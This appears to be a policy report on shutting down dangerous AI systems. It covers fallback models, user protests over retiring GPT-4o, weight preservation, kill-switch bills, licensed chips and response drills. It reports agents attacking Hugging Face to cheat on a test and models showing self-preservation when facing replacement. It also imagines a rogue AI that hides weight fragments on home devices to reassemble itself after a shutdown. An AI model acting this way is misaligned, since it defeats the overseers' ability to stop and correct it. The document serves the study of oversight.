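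SpaceXAI traced the Grok failure to its computing center in Memphis and apologized to the other companies that use the site. Anthropic rents computers there, but it said only that Claude had an infrastructure problem, and nobody has confirmed a common cause. Even so, a customer that switches from one company's model to another's may be relying on computers in the same building, and if officials cut the power there, both models would stop.

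### Keeping a weaker model ready

Under a proposal called safe fallback, regulators would require AI companies and their important customers to keep a replacement ready, much as hospitals have to keep backup generators. The replacement could be a weaker model that people have used for longer and trust more, or a system without AI.

Suppose a company uses a new model to watch its network for intruders, and the developer learns that some copies of that model are planning an attack. The developer would send the company's requests to an older model, using instructions it had already adjusted and tested for the job. The company would call in human security staff to cover what the older model might miss. After finding and fixing the problem, the developer could bring the new model back.

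When Anthropic's safeguards block a request to Fable 5, the request goes to the older Opus 4.8. Moving every customer to the older model at once would be harder, because it would need enough chips and some customers' software might not work with it.

A fallback would also make people more willing to order a shutdown. In the third row of the table above, stopping all frontier models for a week costs about $60 billion. If weaker models could prevent 80 percent of that loss, the cost would fall to $12 billion, and the probability needed to justify a shutdown would fall from 6 percent to 1.2 percent.

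An older, weaker model kept as a replacement has to keep running after the shutdown. If it runs on the same machines as the dangerous model, staff can switch to it only by stopping the dangerous model through software. If they no longer trust the software and cut the power at the breakers, they lose both models. Keeping a copy of the replacement in another building, preferably with separate passwords and staff, would be safer but more expensive. The older model may also share some of the newer one's flaws, so the most critical services need a way to run without AI.

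In a Kiteworks survey reported by ITPro, 79 percent of 459 security and compliance professionals said their organizations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. Kiteworks sells security products, so it benefits from alarming results. Brian Jackson of RAND argues that preparation can be worth the expense, because a company or country that recovers quickly from AI failures may gain more from AI than a rival that adopted it first. But a rival that spends nothing on backups may win customers in the meantime, which is one reason to make backups compulsory.

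### Losing the ability to choose

A safe fallback depends on people still wanting to keep an alternative and having the power to insist on one. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) doubts that this will hold, and argues that people could lose control of their future without any AI escaping or resisting a shutdown.

In their argument, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers, so both have to take some account of what people want. If AI systems come to do most of the work, institutions will need people less. A company that keeps humans in charge of decisions will be slower and more expensive than one that doesn't, and may go out of business. A government that restricts AI may fall behind its rivals. As people lose wages and bargaining power, they will also have less influence over laws that might slow the change.

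People in such a society might still have the legal right to switch the AI off. But they would depend on it for their income and public services, the companies and officials who benefited from it would oppose a shutdown, and people might have to ask an AI what a shutdown would do. Each step toward this situation could look sensible because it would save money and wouldn't seem to make a shutdown impossible.

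The argument relies on AI replacing most human work, which it was nowhere near doing in 2026. Voters could also act while they still have influence, and governments sometimes accept huge losses to avert a danger. In spring 2020 they closed large parts of their economies to slow the spread of COVID-19, and US output fell by more than 7 percent in one quarter. But people could see that danger in crowded hospitals, and governments could let nurses, truck drivers and power plant staff keep working. If AI systems had taken over those jobs, officials would have to choose between stopping essential services and leaving some of the suspect systems running.

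## Users who oppose retiring AI models

Some people object to losing an AI model even when another could do the same work, because they are attached to the original. The best-documented case is GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 to August 2025. Protests persuaded OpenAI to bring it back within days of removing it, but did not stop the company from retiring it six months later.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

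Many users liked GPT-4o's warm, informal style, but the model was sometimes too agreeable. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made the model flatter people and go along with obviously dangerous decisions.

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Users began protesting within hours under the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI changed its mind within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that the model soon returned, but only for paying subscribers.

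OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models offered the personality and creative help users had asked for, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Jones (2026), in *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI made the decision partly because the model's potential harms were difficult to limit. Several lawsuits had alleged that GPT-4o manipulated users' emotions.

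ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so 0.1 percent could be as many as 800,000 people. Campaigners thought the percentage understated GPT-4o's popularity, because free users could not choose the model and paying users had to switch back to it manually. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of paying users.

In *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI) reported on the campaign to save GPT-4o after its retirement. A petition to keep the model in ChatGPT had 23,930 signatures by October 2026. On 28 February more than 30 people held a vigil with hundreds of paper cranes outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters. In July a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to release the weights of one version of GPT-4o, or at least promise not to delete them. OpenAI had not responded by October.

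Developers could still use versions of GPT-4o in their own software after February, but OpenAI plans to withdraw the last of them on 14 January 2027, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026).

Releasing the weights would let these users keep the model for good, but OpenAI could no longer withdraw it. The coalition argued that a release was safe because OpenAI had rated GPT-4o as low risk for cyberattacks, biological threats and autonomous action. However, OpenAI had rated it as medium risk for persuasion.

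### What the protesters wrote

Two studies have analyzed the campaign's posts on X. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts by 381 accounts from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read and labeled every post. About 27 percent of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion. One user, who had named a companion Rui, wrote that without GPT-4o, "he's not Rui". About 13 percent of the posts described relying on the model for work or other practical tasks, and 6 percent did both.

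Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, covered 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts from August 2025 to March 2026. GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, sorted them into categories. Nearly 23,000 posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes to it, and some gave two:

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or the relationship | 37% |
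| The model's style and the quality of its replies | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equal replacement | 28% |
| Wider social or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personal help with work or daily life, or a shared history | 11% |

Of the posts that made a demand, 46 percent wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and 42 percent wanted access to the model. Only 3.5 percent asked for long-term preservation or a way to run it independently.

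These percentages describe posts, not people, and the most upset users probably posted most. Wu's categories are also less reliable than Lai's, because only one person has checked them so far, using a sample of 200 posts and looking only at the reasons.

Both studies suggest that the way OpenAI removed the model caused much of the anger. In Lai's sample, about half of the posts that called the change "forced" or used similar words also made claims about users' rights, compared with 15 percent of the others, although only 31 posts used such language. A company can reduce this anger by giving notice and offering a choice of replacements, but in an emergency it would have to act without notice, which these users resented.

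### Other models that people mourned

Replika, an app that provides AI companions, restricted erotic roleplay in February 2023 after regulators raised concerns about minors. Some users said their companion was gone or had become someone else. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026), an article for Harvard's news service, describes a study that compared Reddit posts from before and after major changes to chatbots. The share of negative posts rose from 13 to 38 percent in Replika communities and from 20 to 33 percent in ChatGPT communities (Landes, *People Are Falling in Love With AI Chatbots*). Replika later gave some long-time users limited access to earlier versions.

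When the companion app Soulmate shut down, some users recreated their companions on other services. Lai found few plans to do the same among GPT-4o's defenders, who tended to believe their companion could not exist without that model.

Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet had a smaller following. The company retired it on 21 July 2025, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. The next month, more than 200 people attended a funeral for it in a San Francisco warehouse, Wired reported.

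The most recent protest concerns GPT-5.6, which OpenAI plans to retire on 23 December 2026 (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*). OpenAI now generally retires models once they are two generations old, to free computing power for newer ones. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-5.6」終了予告にユーザー反発 「GPT-4o」に続き、旧モデルの存続求める声* describes users who threatened to cancel their subscriptions, called the model a creative partner or compared the loss to losing a friend. Some offered to accept usage limits or pay extra to keep it. These users want to keep GPT-5.6 Sol, among other models, even though it took part in the Hugging Face attack while running with reduced safeguards.

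The closest case to a mass shutdown ordered by a government is in China. New rules on humanlike AI services took effect there on 15 July 2026, and the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom humanlike agents beforehand. *The Grief Nobody Counted*, a personal blog post by rawveg, puts the number of deleted companions in the millions and describes a user who knew in advance when hers would disappear. If that number is even roughly right, a government can make companies remove a great many companions at once. But the companies had time to prepare, and China's government tolerates far less protest than most democracies do.

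### How many people are attached

Strong attachment to ChatGPT seems to be rare, but even a small share of its users is a lot of people. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would be about 1.2 million people. The estimate is based on conversations and depends on what OpenAI counted as a sign.

Milder emotional use is common. In a survey of about 2,000 British adults, the UK AI Security Institute found that a third had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year, and about 4 percent did so daily. Its researchers also read posts that members of an online community for AI companion users wrote during service outages. Some users described anxiety, low mood and poor sleep as withdrawal symptoms. The outages were short, and people expected them to end.

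Survey results on AI consciousness vary greatly with the question asked. In a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, a US research group, about one in five American adults said that some AI systems were already sentient, meaning able to have feelings. When Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 Americans about ChatGPT, two thirds gave it at least some chance, however small, of having experiences.

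### Retiring a model without deleting it

Protesters often speak of a retired model as dead, but retirement usually leaves its weights intact:

| Action | What happens | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | The model stops running for a while | Yes, often within hours |
| Retiring | The company stops offering the model | Yes, if it still has the weights and enough chips |
| Deleting the weights | The company erases every copy it has | No, unless someone else has a copy |

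An emergency shutdown only requires pausing the model at first. Investigators would usually want to keep the weights, since they would need them to find out what went wrong.

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models it uses heavily itself, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retirement and record its preferences, but did not commit to acting on them. Keeping every model running would be much more expensive than storing the files, because the cost of running models rises roughly in line with the number on offer.

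Anthropic gave four reasons for promising to keep its models' weights. Some users value particular models, and researchers can still learn from old ones. Models might also have experiences or preferences that matter morally, which Anthropic called its most speculative reason. The fourth was safety, because some Claude models had behaved badly in fictional test scenarios when they faced replacement and had no other way to object. A model that expects its weights to be kept may have less reason to resist a shutdown, but the promise may not make much difference to a model that resists in order to finish a task.

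Anthropic tried the interview on Claude Sonnet 3.6, which was mostly neutral about its retirement but asked for more support for users who would miss it. Anthropic then published advice for those users. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic kept the model available to paying users and gave it a newsletter because it had asked for a place to share its thoughts. Anthropic did not promise to do the same for other models.

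Anthropic seems to have kept its promises so far, though outsiders can verify little of this. It has retired seven more models since Opus 3, the latest on 30 November 2026, and still says it keeps the weights. Its public list of retirements does not show whether Anthropic interviewed all seven.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, called the promises excellent first steps that went further than anything he had seen at other AI companies, and wanted more done to preserve access. Others worry about the effect on people. The title of The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* is itself a criticism. A newsletter for a retired model may encourage the kind of attachment that makes the next retirement harder.

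### Rights for AI and the power to shut it down

In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argue that companies should already be preparing for AI systems with morally important interests. They do not claim that current systems have them. They argue that consciousness might depend on how a system processes information, not on whether it is made of living cells, and that developers might soon build systems with the relevant features. If there is a realistic chance of this, they say, giving those interests no weight would be reckless.

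Critics reply that a model trained on human writing would produce text about having feelings whether or not it had any. Its pleas to stay on are therefore weak evidence that it has feelings, and so is users' fondness for it. This is a good reason to distrust models' statements about themselves, but it does not show that models have no experiences.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks granting rights to AI would be a huge mistake. He told the Guardian in December 2025 that advanced models already showed signs of self-preservation in experiments, and that giving them rights would eventually mean people were not allowed to shut them down. He thinks people would need to be able to defend themselves against an AI system even if it were conscious.

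The best reply to Bengio is that rights have limits. A government can quarantine a sick person or lock up a violent one, even though both have rights. Similarly, an AI system could have a right not to be deleted without good reason, and its operators could still pause it. Jacy Reese Anthis, a co-founder of the Sentience Institute, told the Guardian that people could not live safely with digital minds if the relationship rested on control and coercion.

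Bengio's worry is still reasonable, because people with rights can also go to court. If a judge had to hear the AI's side first, even a day's delay could be too long if the system was copying itself. A law could avoid this by allowing the AI to be paused immediately, with the hearing held afterwards.

The two sides disagree less about what to do in an emergency than about permanent deletion. Pausing an AI system while preserving its weights may save many lives and takes little from the system, even if it has interests. Someone who thinks those interests matter somewhat can therefore support a pause. Permanent deletion is harder for them to justify, but officials would rarely have to decide on it during an emergency.

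### Attachment in an emergency

OpenAI gave in to protesters when keeping GPT-4o was easy, then ignored them once it had decided to retire the model. No government has yet ordered the immediate shutdown of a popular, long-used model because it threatened many lives. The suspension of Fable 5 came too soon after its release to test how users would react to such an order.

Protest probably would not prevent such a shutdown from starting, because staff could carry it out before a campaign began. But it could shorten the shutdown. OpenAI reversed itself within a day in August 2025, much less time than it needed to find every running version of its own model after the Hugging Face breach. A company under similar pressure might restart a model before investigators had finished. The company could resist that pressure more easily if people could see the damage the model had done.

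A researcher cited in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) warned that a model built to be emotionally responsive can lead its users to oppose its retirement. The model does not have to intend this or try to persuade anyone. If companion use keeps growing, many more voters and customers could object to a shutdown than the 0.1 percent who still chose GPT-4o.

A few employees attached to a model could matter more than thousands of petitioners, because they may be able to delay a shutdown or keep a copy of the weights. Anthropic says many people inside the company love Opus 3. Nothing suggests that any of them would disobey an order to stop a dangerous model, and they might find it easier to obey if they knew the shutdown would not destroy the model.

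## Shutdown mechanisms prepared in advance: laws, chips and plans

A clear legal order and a well-practiced procedure would also help staff stop a popular model. American law provides little of either, and the government used export controls to restrict Fable 5. Lawmakers have since proposed direct powers to stop an AI system. Researchers have designed switches to go inside AI chips and written plans for what to do after an AI escapes.

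### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917. These are its main parts:

| Part of the bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Systems covered | Apply to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing at US cloud prices |
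| Companies covered | Apply to companies that offer such a system to others and, with their affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year |
| Shutdown ability | Require the company to be able to stop the model from running, cut off some or all users, and shut the system down |
| Incident reports | Give the company 15 days after learning of a covered incident to report it to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) |
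| Emergency orders | Let the homeland security secretary order a proportionate response to a covered incident, up to a full shutdown |
| Fines | Allow up to $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order |

DHS would also have to consider requiring companies to take gentler steps, such as slowing the model down, disabling one ability, suspending the service, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version.

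An incident would count if the system sabotaged an instruction to shut it down, hid an ability or action from its monitors, or pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. It would also count if unintended behavior caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. DHS could therefore act before anyone was hurt, but only after an incident had occurred.

A company that received an order would have to preserve the weights and records, warn its users and confirm that it had complied. DHS would then verify compliance. The company could ask DHS to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. It could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

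The fines are small for the largest developers. Anthropic's sales were about $183 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so its fines for defying an order would be at most a ninth of the sales it would lose by obeying. The attorney general could also ask a court to enforce the law, which would probably worry a company more than the fines.

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends on 3 January, after which its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, listed at least 11 cosponsors by early October, two of them Republicans. Democrats will control both chambers in January (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), but President Trump could still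 veto the bill.

### What the bill would miss

The bill might not cover the breach that prompted it. An incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. The model behind most of the attack was also unreleased, so OpenAI was not offering it to anyone.

A lawyer could argue the opposite, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in "a controlled environment" and agents that have reached the internet are no longer in one. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", a phrase that seems to describe OpenAI's test well.

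GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was on sale, but the revenue test might exclude it too. A model released in 2026 had no revenue in 2025, so if the test applies to each model separately, the law would not cover it until 2027 at the earliest. Any new model would also be exempt in its first months, when people know least about it. DHS could fix this, because the bill lets it redefine the companies and systems covered, but only Congress could remove the exception for testing.

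Companies also have a long time to report incidents. If OpenAI had treated the alert of 27 June as a covered incident, its report would have been due on 12 July, a day after the agents first took data from Hugging Face.

The bill would probably not cover many open-weight models either. At $2 per chip per hour, $100 million pays for 25,000 H100 chips for about 12 weeks. Mistral AI trained its previous flagship on 3,000 chips, which would have had to run for nearly two years to cost that much. Even for a covered model, an order to the developer would not stop copies on other people's computers.

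### Other laws and proposals

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a simpler AI Emergency Button Act. Anyone selling an advanced model in the United States would have to give it a kill switch, but the company would decide when to use it, so the bill would not help if the company were reluctant to do so. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it. *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports his objection that such an open-ended requirement might cover search engines and the software doctors use for prescriptions. Paul proposed a committee to study superintelligence instead, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay.

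In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. The requirement would have applied before training began, so it would have covered unreleased models that Lieu's bill may miss. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

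On 18 September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to study the idea again. According to La Nación's *Oficial y confirmado* (2026), the study was to include continuing independent checks that a kill switch works. The agencies' report in November recommended letting state officials halt a model immediately if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. Unlike DHS under Lieu's bill, the officials would not have to wait for an incident. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that they would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and that a developer could ask a court to suspend the order.

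The state would use this power when a company refused to act, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The report would also shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. Under that deadline, officials would have learned of the 27 June alert 12 days before the breach. But California's current law sets a high bar for what companies must report, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). A shorter deadline would therefore help only if the state also widened the definition of a reportable incident, which the report recommends too.

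Neither the European Union nor China has a law specifically for stopping a rogue AI. The EU's AI Act will require a stop button or similar procedure on systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. It also lets the European Commission demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. China's 2023 rules on generative AI let regulators suspend a service for serious violations, though they mainly concern content. Both sets of rules largely exempt research and testing before release, which leaves much the same gap as Lieu's bill.

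| Measure | Who could decide to stop the model | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The company or DHS | In a House committee at last report |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company | Not passed; Paul blocked a quick vote |
| California's SB 1047 | The company | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California's November 2026 report | State officials, if the company refuses | Recommendations only |
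| EU stop-button rule | People overseeing a high-risk system | Adopted but not yet in effect |
| China's generative AI rules | Regulators | In effect for public services |

### Chips that need a license

All these measures depend on a company obeying the law. Some researchers would rather build a limit into the chips, so that each one works only while it has a valid license. The process would be roughly this:

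1. The manufacturer puts a unique key and a usage counter in a protected part of the chip.
2. A licensing authority sends the chip a digitally signed permit for a fixed amount of time or computing.
3. The chip checks the signature and counts down as it works.
4. If no new permit arrives in time, the chip stops or becomes very slow.

To stop an AI, the authority would stop renewing the permits. This requires no shutdown signal, so an AI could not keep its chips running by blocking one. But the method can be slow. If permits last 30 days and expire at different times, the average chip runs for another 15 days. One-day permits would reduce that to 12 hours, but a day-long failure of the licensing service would then stop every chip that depended on it. Issuing daily permits for 10 million chips would be manageable, at about 116 a second.

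Some of the parts needed for shutdown controls built into chips already exist. Nvidia's recent AI chips check that their built-in software carries a valid signature, and they can prove their identity to another computer. Intel has sold server processors with features that customers unlock by buying a license. But no complete system is ready. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rated the readiness of controls built into chips as low, meaning that no working prototype existed. It rated the readiness of data-center controls, including switches for a center's chips, as high.

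The protected part would have to withstand attempts to alter its software, reset the counter, extract the keys or disturb the voltage so that the chip skipped a check. A government that owned the chips could spend months on such attacks in a laboratory. An escaped AI without human help could attack only through software, so a license might work better against the AI than against a state that wanted to keep its machines on.

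Chips already sold would remain a problem for years. Barnett and colleagues cite a forecast that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years. If it did, and every new chip needed a license, the older chips would supply only a tenth of the total after two years, but they could still run a great many copies of existing models. A software update might add a weaker form of license to some of the older chips if their owners agreed to install it.

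Current US efforts mostly aim to locate chips. Lawmakers want to add the Chip Security Act, which concerns location checks on exported chips, to the annual defense bill. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia has said it will make some overseas cloud companies verify where its chips are. These checks would help responders find hidden compute but would not switch anything off.

A switch on every chip would also attract attackers. Nvidia's security chief, David Reber, argued in 2025 that building kill switches into chips would be a gift to hackers and hostile governments. An attacker who disabled the licensing service could stop a hospital's software along with the dangerous model, and one who stole the signing keys could keep an escaped AI running. A government that controlled the service could cut off a rival country or its own critics.

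Dividing control would reduce these dangers. If five countries each held a key and every permit needed three signatures, no country could issue or block a permit alone, though any three could do either. The United States and China would both have to trust the arrangement, which is hard to imagine now. In 2025 Chinese officials summoned Nvidia over fears that the chips it sold in China already had a hidden way to shut them down.

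### Plans for the response

Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) sorts emergencies into three classes by how much infrastructure people would have to restrict. Within each class, the response depends on whether the AI is working against people or got out of control by accident.

| Class | What has to stop | If an AI is working against people | If it is an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
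| 0 | At most one data center | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems | Automatic kill switches, required human approval |
| 1 | Parts of the critical infrastructure | Cutting networks, denying the AI computing power | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators, splitting up a national network |
| 2 | Power or production over a wide area | Shutting them down despite catastrophic side effects | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries |

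For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which act automatically at a preset limit and are easy to reset. Stock exchanges use them to halt trading after a sharp fall. They would suit cases where many AI agents trigger one another's actions faster than people can follow, because cutting the connections between the agents ends the problem. They should also fail safe, so that a damaged circuit breaker disconnects the system.

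An AI working against people would adapt to such measures. In that case, Gruetzemacher wants officials to escalate deliberately, getting higher authorization for each step, and to keep each measure in place until they confirm that the danger is over. He would reserve Class 2 for cases where humanity was about to lose control of its future, because shutting down power and production could endanger billions of people.

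Responders might not know at first which kind of emergency they faced. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, was deliberate, but its apparent aim was only to cheat on a test. Either kind would have called for a similar first step, isolating the AI systems. A more serious limitation is that Gruetzemacher leaves out how people would detect and verify an incident, the steps that took OpenAI longest.

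Barnett and colleagues start earlier, with finding the hardware that a rogue AI is using, for example through its network addresses. To make it harder for the AI to spread, they would also have cloud companies, financial services and online job platforms check their customers' identities, and use public campaigns to ask people not to cooperate with rogue AI systems. They warn that tracking down an AI running on many personal computers could be effectively impossible.

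They mainly discuss a longer halt to dangerous AI work. In a plan they call "Last-minute Wake-up", governments do little until AI causes substantial harm, then deal with the emergency and put the world's AI chips under control. Most of the plans they compared depend on at least some technology that is far from ready.

Two RAND plans from 2025 focus more on institutions. Somani and colleagues emphasize preparing organizations and coordinating among them, while Boudreaux and colleagues outline what governments need to have in place first. A playbook from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, grades loss of control by how severe and how lasting it is. It recommends limiting where people use AI systems, what tools those systems have and what they may do without approval, which would leave less to shut down in an emergency.

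### Removing the AI before power returns

Gruetzemacher points out that a power cut leaves an AI's weights intact, so people who restored power and connections without removing the AI would face the same problem again. He imagines an AI that hides pieces of its weights on many home devices, along with a small program that reads the news and reassembles the AI when the emergency measures seem to be ending.

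Even without such a plan, a few missed copies could undo the work. If responders removed 999 of 1,000 copies and the last one doubled its numbers every week, there would be 1,024 copies after ten weeks. Responders therefore also have to close the security flaws that let the AI spread.

Before restarting a machine, they would need to save the evidence, repair those flaws, replace passwords and reinstall the software from a trusted copy. Gruetzemacher suggests that data centers then start in a safe mode for checks before returning to normal work. If doubts remained, officials could restore electricity but leave networks disconnected, or replace the computers entirely. He thinks officials would be unlikely to accept that cost unless the AI had already done nearly existential damage.

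Michael Vermeer of RAND has proposed using other AI systems to remove a rogue AI. One kind would find it and delete it. Another, which he calls "digital vermin", would spread quickly and compete with it for computing power. Gruetzemacher thinks both would be more useful for removal than for initial containment, because they could not cut off an AI's power or network as directly. The first kind would probably need as much freedom as the rogue AI, so people would have to be very sure they could stop it afterwards.

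### Would monitoring do more good?

The events of July 2026 mostly support Bill Gates's preference for monitoring. OpenAI could already stop its agents, so a law requiring only a kill switch would have changed little. Such a law could create false confidence, because a company might pass an inspection by stopping its own service while copies ran elsewhere.

Supporters of Lieu's bill reply that no law ensures a developer can shut down a model that slips out of human control, as Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI says in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). This is a fair point, because AI systems are becoming more complicated and a company could lose the ability to shut them down without noticing.

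Monitoring alone is also not enough. On 27 June the monitoring worked, but OpenAI's staff let the test continue. Faster reports and a clear power to order a shutdown would address that failure better than another off switch, if they also covered tests.

### What a realistic drill would test

Lieu's bill would require companies to be able to shut a model down, but not to rehearse it. The California report would have them demonstrate that they can. A demonstration that everyone expects, on a quiet afternoon, would be too easy. A realistic drill would include most of the following:

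- An unclear alarm arrives at night. Some of the alarms in a series of drills are false, to see whether staff also stop systems needlessly.
- The senior executives are unreachable, so the person on call has to decide.
- The organizers have started harmless programs in neglected parts of the network and on rented machines, and staff have to find them all.
- Staff must assume that an intruder controls their software. They cut every source of power to one room and prevent the cloud from restarting its jobs elsewhere.
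- Customers switch to a fallback.
- One of the harmless programs is hidden in a backup, and staff have to catch it before it restarts.

The organizers would measure how long it took to stop the first and last programs, and could compare those times with OpenAI's response in July.

Success in one drill would not prove much about the search. Even if staff found all 20 hidden programs, their true miss rate could be as high as about 14 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. An AI trying to hide would also be harder to find than programs that were not.

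The power cut need not be expensive if done one room at a time. At $2 per chip per hour, idling 10,000 chips for six hours costs $120,000, plus any losses to customers. Companies that rent their computers would have to involve the building's owner, whose electricians control the breakers.

An outside auditor that the company can't easily replace should judge the result. According to CalMatters, Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so they can keep working with them. The California report suggests that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors.
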